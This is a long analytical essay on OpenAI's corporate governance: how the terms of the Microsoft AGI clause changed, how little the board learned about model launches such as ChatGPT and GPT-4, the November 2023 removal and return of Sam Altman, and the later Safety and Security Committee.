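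The two companies said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April, they changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence would still last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could serve its products from any cloud. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

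| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to AGI models | None | Until 2032 | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Excluded AGI | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
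| Microsoft's rights to secret research methods | Excluded AGI | Until the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are probably right about the most important parts, since neither Microsoft's access to the models nor its income from them now depends on AGI. The announcement did not mention the panel or the research methods, so a small part of the clause may still apply.

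Microsoft therefore had little reason to object when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026. Under the terms OpenAI had advertised in 2023, a board vote that OpenAI had reached AGI would have cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, from the new model.

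## What the board could learn about and stop

OpenAI's directors could vote to declare AGI or hold back a dangerous model, but only if they knew what the company had built. Someone had to assess a model before launch and tell the directors the result, and a majority of them had to act in time. Between 2019 and 2023 OpenAI developed a process for assessing models, but it seems to have left the later steps largely to its executives' goodwill.

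### A "second key"

In an October 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed a more definite arrangement, a "Safety Board" with the two of them as its first members and perhaps three more to follow within a year. He called it the "second key" for releases, according to a guide to the trial exhibits on TechYes. Both the lab and the Safety Board would have had to agree before anything was released.

No published rule from 2019 to 2023 appears to have given OpenAI's directors a right like this, and Altman did not include one in the list of safeguards he gave the Senate. But the board's more general power allowed a majority of the directors to overrule the executives on a launch without dismissing anyone.

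If the directors do nothing, the company launches the model when the board has only a general power to intervene, but not when the launch requires the board's approval. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the directors hear about a dangerous launch in time, and an 80% chance that they vote to stop it if they do. With only a general power to intervene, they would stop it 40% of the time. If the company needed their approval, it would have to tell them about the launch first, and the figure would rise to 80%, provided it told them the truth.

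An outside director who heard about a launch the day before could not have forced a vote in time. The 2016 bylaws required 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, and Altman could block a written decision by refusing to sign it.

### The committee that reviewed the models

OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed models through a joint committee called the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft described the committee in a policy document for the British government, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023. The companies had set up the committee's processes in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in further products. Reviewers tried to find out what the model could do, among other things. The companies had put several models through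 the process, including GPT-4.

Microsoft was presenting its safety work to a government, so it had a reason to make the committee sound thorough. Toner was less favorable in her deposition for the 2026 trial, saying that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, took her to mean that there was no clear-cut way to test whether a model was safe. If so, even fully informed directors would have had to decide on uncertain evidence.

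OpenAI also had limited influence over how Microsoft used its models. It warned Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's outside directors would probably have found it even harder than its executives did to slow Microsoft down.

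### How the directors got their information

Three directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI and could see what was happening there. The others relied mainly on what those three and other executives told them. By 2023, McCauley had come to see this as a weakness. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to The Mendocino Voice.

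It is unclear how often the board met. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever at his deposition in October 2025, he could not remember. He said he had seen McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and that she and Toner attended some meetings in person. He believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. He said both women seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, but he found it hard to judge.

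The lawyer presumably wanted to show that the two directors who helped remove Altman were out of touch. If they were, that would also be a flaw in OpenAI's oversight, since supporters of the structure were relying on these directors to protect the public. In 2017 Karnofsky had planned to visit about once a week, but there is no sign that Toner or McCauley had such regular contact with the staff.

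Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 as an outsider before its release, later said that, as far as he could tell, the directors had not tried the model and did not know how easily people could get around its safeguards. He could not see everything the board received, and the three employee directors certainly knew the model well. But an outside director, even one without a technical background, could have learned a good deal from using GPT-4 for an afternoon.

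The charity had little or no staff to help the board. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified he knew of no research the charity had produced and no full-time employees there before March 2026. As Microsoft's chief executive, he might not have known who worked at the charity, but Altman did not dispute the lack of full-time employees when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised it. Altman answered that the charity's wealth was mainly equity that it could not readily sell. He said it had lacked the means to make grants until very recently, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

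His answer explains why the charity did not employ people to give away money, but not why the board had no staff to check on the company. Five analysts at $400,000 a year would have cost $2 million annually, or 0.02% of what Microsoft agreed to invest in January 2023. The for-profit subsidiary could have paid for them. The directors may have had part-time or outside advisers, but none appear in the accounts of how they learned about OpenAI's models.

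They could also learn from employees who were willing to speak to them, though this had risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* summarises a March 2025 report by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal on a dispute between Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. After Murati complained about his management, Altman reportedly brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever called this retaliation in his 2023 memo to the outside directors, but his information came from Murati and he did not ask the head of human resources about it. If the account is right, analysts alone would not have solved the directors' problem, because one of the executives who knew most had reason to be careful about talking to the board.

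### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. She told the jury the same thing in her video deposition two years later, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Learning of it that way had not surprised her, because she was used to the board not knowing much. She had concluded from this that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company, Lopatto reported.

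By "we" Toner must have meant the outside directors, since the three employees on the board presumably knew about the launch. Shivon Zilis, another outside director, supported her account. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk and has children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness. But she had left the board eight months before it dismissed Altman, so she was not defending her own decision.

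When PYMNTS asked OpenAI about Toner's podcast interview, the company pointed to a statement it had already given the podcast. The trial does not appear to have produced any evidence that the outside directors knew about the launch in advance.

OpenAI's executives had some excuse for treating ChatGPT's launch as minor. They presented it as a free research preview, and it ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which was less capable than the unreleased GPT-4. If they had told the board, it would probably have let them go ahead. The incident is therefore much better evidence of poor communication than of a danger the board would have prevented.

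Still, the launch of ChatGPT mattered greatly to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had warned in its Charter about a competitive race that left no time for safety, and the launch set off a rush by other companies to build rival products. They were responding more to the public release of a chatbot than to any new ability in the model. A review triggered only by a model's level of capability could easily have missed this effect, which is a good reason to have directors who consider more than test results.

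### Three GPT-4 features and a test in India

Hagey, drawing on accounts from insiders, reported that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's report.

This is more serious than silence about ChatGPT, because directors who believe that a feature has passed review have no reason to ask about it. The episode also shows that the board did get some briefing on GPT-4's safety, and that a persistent director could check what she had heard. Altman might have confused features that the committee had discussed with those it had approved, but even then the directors could not have relied on his briefings, and most of them would not have had time to check every one.

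Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, Hagey reported. An outside director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman attended the meeting but did not mention the test, according to Windows Central.

Microsoft had given a different account of its Indian tests in February 2023. It told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", and that the lessons had helped with the new Bing. Both accounts could be right if Microsoft switched to GPT-4 after the tests began.

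Microsoft was primarily responsible for getting approval for its own test. The complaint that Altman did not tell the board about the test is fair only if he already knew about it, as the reports imply. Even if he had told the directors at the meeting, they could not have stopped the test from starting. They might have been able to end it early, but this would have meant confronting Microsoft, which supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power.

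### Who cleared GPT-4 Turbo?

The third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the joint safety board. TokenFeed reported that she checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and made sure the model went through the review.

Molo gave the jury a different version when he asked David Schizer, his expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's reported account is more believable on this point, because she was there and Molo's question was not evidence. But TokenFeed is a minor outlet, and Sutskever did not know whether the review had taken place.

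Sutskever had included the episode in his memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati. At his deposition he admitted he had never spoken to Kwon about it and had relied on what Murati told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors therefore received a secondhand accusation about a safety review. A small staff could probably have settled the matter by asking Kwon and checking the committee's records.

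If TokenFeed is right, the review still took place because Murati did not take Altman's word for it, and the board of directors had no part in that.

### Resistance or misunderstanding?

Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the decision to remove Altman. She testified that the directors had talked about a "pattern of behavior" related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She had earlier accused him on a podcast of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and of not disclosing his role in the OpenAI Startup Fund.

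McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. She said doubts were growing about whether the board was providing meaningful oversight, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

Altman rejected these accusations, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He told Molo that the trouble had been miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He also doubted that his lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal and pointed out that the board had asked him to come back the next morning.

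Several witnesses criticised Altman's honesty, but not all of them were independent. Sutskever took much of his evidence from Murati, and the outside directors took much of theirs from Sutskever. Toner's complaints about ChatGPT and the GPT-4 features are stronger evidence, because she was on the board at the time and was describing what its members had heard. Her complaints do not prove that Altman meant to mislead anyone, but his intentions made little difference to public safety, since directors misinformed by accident are just as likely to let a dangerous model through.

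Schizer told the jury that directors of a nonprofit oversee the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it themselves, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is an especially important part of that role. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it did not need one, a board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. A board also could not accept a chief executive who failed to provide complete and reliable information.

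Schizer based his opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. Musk's side had paid him $300,000 to $375,000 by then, at $1,500 an hour, and he had never been an expert witness before. When a defence lawyer pressed him on his ignorance of AI technology, he replied that he did not need to understand it to know what a nonprofit's board should do. That seems right, because a director can insist on accurate answers without being an engineer.

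His standard is demanding for the directors as well as Altman. Outsiders held a majority of the seats until July 2023. After the surprise of ChatGPT, they could have voted to require advance notice or board approval of every major release. They could also have routinely demanded the joint safety board's records and hired someone to read them. They apparently did none of this. They would have needed to agree among themselves, and they could not even agree on new directors. Executives might have ignored such rules, but the board could then have cited a clear breach and relied less on a general impression of dishonesty.

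### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. It is a committee of the charity's board, and under terms the attorneys general obtained in 2025, it can halt a release. Previously, directors had to either trust the chief executive's judgement about a model or use a vague general authority against him. Now, if they think a model needs another month of testing, the committee can delay its release without dismissing anyone.

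Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she had worried after November 2023 because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In September 2026 OpenAI partly addressed this concern by appointing Paul Christiano to the charity's board and the committee.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated advanced models for the US government. Sutskever, an employee with a large financial stake, was probably the director who best understood the technology on the old board. Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, do not work for the company's chief executive and can question its tests.

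Christiano is joining the charity's board but, according to the OpenAI Foundation, is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, like Kolter. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards. His observer role appears to meet California's condition that a second director should serve only on the charity's board. He remains a government adviser, but in that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. The committee has therefore gained his expertise partly by taking it away from the government's own testing.

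The committee still depends on what the company finds out and passes on. In 2024 OpenAI had only about a week to run safety tests on GPT-4o before its launch that May. An OpenAI representative said the company had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming. A new Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of the risks and advised the company's leaders, according to the Sun Journal. The fallback plan was sensible, but a committee that gets its evidence in the last few days before a launch has little time to question that evidence.

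OpenAI has also lost some of the people whose warnings might have reached the committee. Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and would also dissolve the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Other employees still do safety work, but directors benefit from having people in the company whose main job is to consider risks beyond the next product.

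| Step | 2019 to 2023 | With the Safety and Security Committee | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the model | A joint committee with Microsoft reviewed models above certain capability levels. | The company tests its models, and an advisory group reports the risks to its leaders. | Whether the directors see full test results or only summaries |
| Telling the directors | Outsiders relied mainly on executives. | The committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. | How early it hears about a release, and whether it has its own staff |
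| Stopping the release | A majority of the board could overrule the executives. | The committee can halt a release. | Whether it has ever done so |

The committee's power to halt a release is also weaker than the second key Altman proposed in 2015, unless the company has to wait for the committee's decision. OpenAI's page on its structure describes the committee's role only in general terms, as "providing governance" over safety and security. If the company must bring every major model to the committee and wait for an answer, an incident like the launch of ChatGPT should not happen again, but if it only has to obey an order to stop, the committee could still hear about a release too late to stop it.

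There is no public sign that the committee has ever halted a release. It may have persuaded the company to delay a model or add safeguards in private, which would be a better result than a public confrontation. It may also have approved everything it reviewed. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing what the committee has asked for and how the company has responded.

The power to stop a launch would matter less if the main danger came from a model that OpenAI used only internally. Such a model could help write software or design its successor for months before anyone proposed releasing it. The committee's responsibility for safety practices across OpenAI seems broad enough to cover internal use, but the power to stop a launch does not obviously include the power to switch off a system that employees already rely on.

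## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

As far as outsiders know, OpenAI's directors never ordered the company to hold back a model between 2019 and 2023. They did use their strongest power, the power to dismiss the chief executive, when they removed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. He was back by the following Wednesday, although no investor, manager or employee had the legal right to overrule the directors during those five days.

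### The case against Altman

Bloomberg reported from the 2026 trial that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Helen Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began partly when Sutskever confided some of those concerns, according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

Other directors asked Sutskever to put his case in writing, and he produced a 52-page report. Piedmont Exedra quotes him as accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

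Mira Murati supplied much of his material. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that, by some accounts, this material included screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about Altman's time running Y Combinator. Murati had taken her complaints to Altman first. In a September 2022 document, she told him that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was causing chaos, and that the pressure to change priorities never stopped.

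On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The vote was 4–0, the minimum needed to act on a board of six. The directors did not have to show cause or consult any investor.

### From Friday to Sunday

The directors told Altman of his removal at noon the next day, in a video call that did not include Greg Brockman, the board's chair. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. The board expected "a seamless transition" under Murati while it looked for a permanent successor. It also removed Brockman as a director and expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day.

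The board had the authority to make all these decisions, but some of them worked only if other people cooperated. It could not make Brockman keep working after taking away his board seat, or make Murati defend its actions after promoting her.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had known nothing about the removal beforehand and that the directors could not give him clear reasons for it. He suspected "jealousies" and called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. Microsoft said publicly on Friday that it remained committed to OpenAI and to working with Murati, but it privately pressed hard for Altman's return, according to Fried and Reiter. So did the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers.

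Fan and Nguyen write that by Saturday, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back. Altman later complained in a text to Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If this is true, the directors were having doubts within a day of removing him, before most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Murati was also trying to bring Altman back. Their texts mention that she "rehired" him, though it is unclear in what role. An interim chief executive can normally hire people, but the board could overrule her. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. It had earlier approached the head of Anthropic about the job and a merger. The directors told staff that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

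At about 2.30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had explained to her why Altman could not be chief executive, and they did not want him to join their meeting. At that point the board still seemed to be in control. It had dismissed one chief executive and replaced another who resisted, and it could keep replacing them as long as three of its four members agreed.

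### The staff letter and the settlement

Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team. On Monday 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Other counts range from nearly 670 to more than 750, probably because people kept signing. The employees told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

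Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever signed it too. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, meaning a desperate last attempt. The other three directors still had a majority on the four-member board without him. Murati had told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But early on Monday she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign", citing Sutskever's signature.

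OpenAI announced a settlement late on 21 November, California time. The table compares its terms with the employees' demands, using Fan and Nguyen's account of both.

| What the employees demanded | What they got |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman back at OpenAI | Both returned to their jobs, but neither regained his seat on the board at first. |
| The resignation of every director | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. |
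| Two new lead independent directors, with Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as their choices | Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair. The economist Lawrence Summers took the other seat. |

The employees did not get everything they asked for, because only the directors could elect their own successors. This gave the directors bargaining power even after they had lost nearly all their support in the company. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

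Microsoft had some influence over who else joined the board. GeekWire reported that Nadella opposed two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the games executive Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman was still helping to sound out candidates for the board that would supervise him, and consulting OpenAI's largest investor about them.

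### What the staff and Microsoft could threaten

OpenAI had been about to let employees sell their units to investors at a reported valuation of $86 billion. An earlier sale that year had valued the company at $29 billion. Units worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for almost $3 million at the new one, ignoring dilution.

After Altman's removal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' units and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. The sale closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion. According to the note, the employees' equity had risen by nearly 300% since the previous sale, but the increase was about 176%, which nearly tripled its value.

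Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of units, and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned and a 20% chance if he didn't. His return would raise her expected proceeds by $1.4 million. Signing the letter carried little risk for her, because the board could hardly punish nine-tenths of the staff and Microsoft was offering everyone a job.

Leaving would have cost the employee more than signing the letter, because a mass departure would have ended the 20% chance of a sale, which was worth $400,000 to her. But if she expected most of her colleagues to leave anyway, her units would soon be worthless whether she stayed or not. The threat therefore became more believable as more people made it. The board also could not have relied on contracts to keep employees, because California law generally voids agreements that stop them from joining a competitor.

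Microsoft could make its offer because it would have kept its licence to the existing models even if OpenAI had collapsed. "We have agency," Nadella told the court. He had also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Microsoft's profits from their later work would have been uncapped, and the work would not have been under a charity's control.

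Microsoft still had good reasons to prefer an intact OpenAI. It had billions of dollars at stake and customers who relied on OpenAI's models, and its share price had fallen on the news of Altman's dismissal. Its contracts with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing AGI independently, so OpenAI's directors might have had a legal objection to an Altman-led lab at Microsoft, though there is no sign that they raised it. A lawsuit could have taken years, and they were days from losing most of their staff.

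Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft does not seem to have threatened this in November 2023, and its contracts would have made such a threat hard to carry out. But it was free to offer people jobs, and that alone could put enough pressure on the board.

### Would better preparation have saved the decision?

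In December 2023 OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events surrounding Altman's removal. OpenAI published a summary the following March. The review found that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but in a rush. They did not warn key stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that they had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

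The directors could have avoided some of these mistakes while keeping their plans secret. They could have checked Sutskever's allegations with the people involved, prepared an explanation with examples, and found a permanent successor who was willing to take over. A Business Standard columnist thought the board had barely considered succession, and its appointment of two interim chief executives in three days supports that view.

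Most of all, the directors needed to know whether Murati would support them. Khaleej Times reported that she testified she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. But Toner said Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", because Toner thought Murati herself had a central part to play in legitimizing the decision.

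Both accounts could be accurate. Murati had complained about how Altman managed people, and the directors seem to have assumed she would therefore want him gone. She then asked for a better explanation of a decision that rested partly on her own evidence. The directors could not easily give the staff that explanation without revealing their source, and Toner said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her role. The directors should have settled this with her before they made her chief executive.

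Warning other people would have been riskier. If Altman and Brockman had learned of the plan, they could have tried to persuade Sutskever, whose vote was essential and who changed his mind within three days of the announcement. If Nadella had known, he would have had more time to organise opposition. The board's thin majority was a good reason to keep the plan secret, but it did not justify being so poorly prepared for what followed the announcement.

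The directors only had to persuade some of the 770 employees to stay. With 300 of them, OpenAI would still have had about three times as many employees as when it announced the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and it would have kept its models and its contracts for computing power. But those 300 might not have included enough people who could train the next model, and investors might have refused to fund that work.

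A better explanation from the board would probably have made the staff less united and got the directors a better settlement. It is much less clear that it would have kept Altman out, because the share sale and Microsoft's offer gave people reasons to want him back regardless of the explanation.

Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to ifeng's *Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's dismissal* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Her claim is hard to test because she was partly responsible for the danger she describes. The board had chosen her to lead the company, so her being the first to sign the letter gave employees more reason to expect a collapse.

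### Did this test a safety safeguard?

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as causes, and attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) went too far in taking this to mean that the board should not have fired him, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it.

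OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but that OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report. WilmerHale was working for a committee of the new board, which was formed under the deal that brought Altman back. But some of the findings favoured the old directors. WilmerHale concluded that their announcement had accurately described their reasons for removing Altman, and Taylor told reporters that they had "acted in good faith", according to O'Brien and Hadero.

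Murati's testimony partly fits the finding about safety. She said her concerns about Altman were "completely management related", but she also accused him of misleading her about whether a new model needed a safety review, which would be both a management and a safety problem.

Other evidence suggests that the directors were thinking about safety. Sutskever mentioned safe AGI in his report. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

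The directors' own explanation makes sense of most of this. They believed they could no longer supervise Altman, after incidents such as learning of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They had not found a particular product that was too dangerous to release, but they relied on Altman to tell them about any such product. The board's oversight was supposed to catch such dangers, so its failure was a reason to act even before one appeared.

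The crisis therefore tested only part of the safeguard. The board would need to be able to replace a chief executive who refused to stop a dangerous project, and in November 2023 it could not keep a replacement in office. But the crisis did not show how employees would have reacted to evidence of a specific danger. The people who signed the letter rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, and the directors had given them little reason to believe it.

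If the directors had shown the staff that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, some employees would surely have supported a halt, since many had joined because of the mission. But a model that capable might also have made OpenAI worth far more than $86 billion, so employees and investors would have had even more money at stake.

### Boards that do too little

Legal scholars have drawn nearly opposite lessons from the crisis. Roberto Tallarita thinks it showed how hard it is for a board with a social purpose to resist "the overwhelming force of the profit motive", which he saw in investors such as Microsoft and Thrive. He added that protecting directors from investors is not enough, because somebody also has to hold the directors to their mission, and attorneys general are too busy. In December 2023 he had argued that, in the long term, companies' own rules could not replace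 government regulation of catastrophic risks, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more of the blame on employees and suppliers. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for what can happen to a public company with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers to buy the company and raise its profits by polluting more. Each shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who fear such a takeover may increase pollution themselves before anyone makes a bid.

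OpenAI's board did not have to fear a takeover of this kind. According to the note, OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders but had given a share of its future profits to "superstakeholders", parties that could do it more harm. Ordinary shareholders can sell or complain, but OpenAI's employees could stop building its models, and Microsoft supplied its computers. The note also suggests that the directors were too far from daily work to anticipate how the employees or Microsoft would react.

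Tallarita's argument explains Altman's return much better than his removal. A board that always gave in to the profit motive would not have dismissed a successful chief executive while employees were waiting to sell their units at triple the old price. Tallarita also assumes that the directors acted because of safety concerns, which WilmerHale denied, but his point about pressure from investors does not depend on the directors' motive.

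The letter also does not prove that equity turned the staff against the board. By the note's own reasoning, employees who earn only a salary want their company to be stable, so they too would have had good reason to oppose a sudden dismissal that put their jobs at risk. Sutskever had a large stake in OpenAI and still voted to remove Altman. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman, whom they knew, over four directors who would not explain themselves.

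### Boards that do too much

Fried and Reiter see the crisis as a case of "double trouble", in which directors who answer to nobody hurt both investors and their own mission. They note that Sutskever and Murati eventually left to found competing companies, and they doubt that directors chosen by people with money at stake would have allowed any of this.

Altman's removal put investors at real risk, but there is little evidence that it did them lasting harm. Three months later, the employee share sale priced OpenAI at nearly three times its value in early 2023.

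The argument that the directors defeated their own mission is weaker still. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati later that year, so other things may have influenced their decisions to leave. Fried and Reiter count Murati among the safety-minded people OpenAI lost, but she had campaigned for Altman's return. The new board also created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors might have fired Altman for reasons unrelated to safety, or because "they just did not like him", in which case his return did not defeat a safety goal.

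At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, their other example, the independent directors and the owner, Unilever, settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years and then fought in public for more than four. Unilever moved the brand into a separate company in 2025. The new owner limited the directors' terms to nine years, which forced out the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

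No investor could rewrite OpenAI's rules to remove a director, yet most of the board was gone in five days. Its directors had more legal power but lasted a much shorter time once the dispute was public. The main difference was that OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to take the business elsewhere.

Fried and Reiter use "kill switch" to mean a rule at Anthropic that lets a large majority of stockholders dismiss the people who guard its mission. They think the rule lowers the risk to investors but makes the guardians less able to protect the public. OpenAI's investors got the result they wanted in 2023 without such a rule, which casts doubt on how much difference a kill switch would make.

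### Good powers, badly used

A third explanation is that the directors had enough power but used it badly. WilmerHale's criticisms support this explanation, as does Nadella's complaint that he could not get a clear answer. Staff also criticized "the process" by which the board had removed Altman and Brockman. In lecture slides on AI companies, Gadinis (2026) makes the general point that a legal structure can give directors more freedom to choose but "never guarantees the choice".

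This explanation accounts for the confusion of that weekend better than the other two. It also fits the fact that almost all the staff opposed the directors. A financial motive alone might have divided employees by how much equity they held.

Gadinis treats the board's power as complete and its failure as a lack of skill, but he also describes "parallel power centers" forming at OpenAI from 2019 while the board kept formal control. However well the directors had planned, Microsoft would still have had its licence and employees would still have had their units. The board had also shrunk to six members, half of them employees, so the directors who removed Altman could not spare a single vote and had to act quickly and secretly. Some of what looks like incompetence therefore came from the board's own weakness.

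The explanations differ most clearly on whether a well-prepared dismissal would have worked. It would still have failed, perhaps more slowly, if employees and investors always prevail, but it should have worked if the only problem was how the directors handled it. OpenAI's board has not dismissed another chief executive since, so there is no second case to compare.
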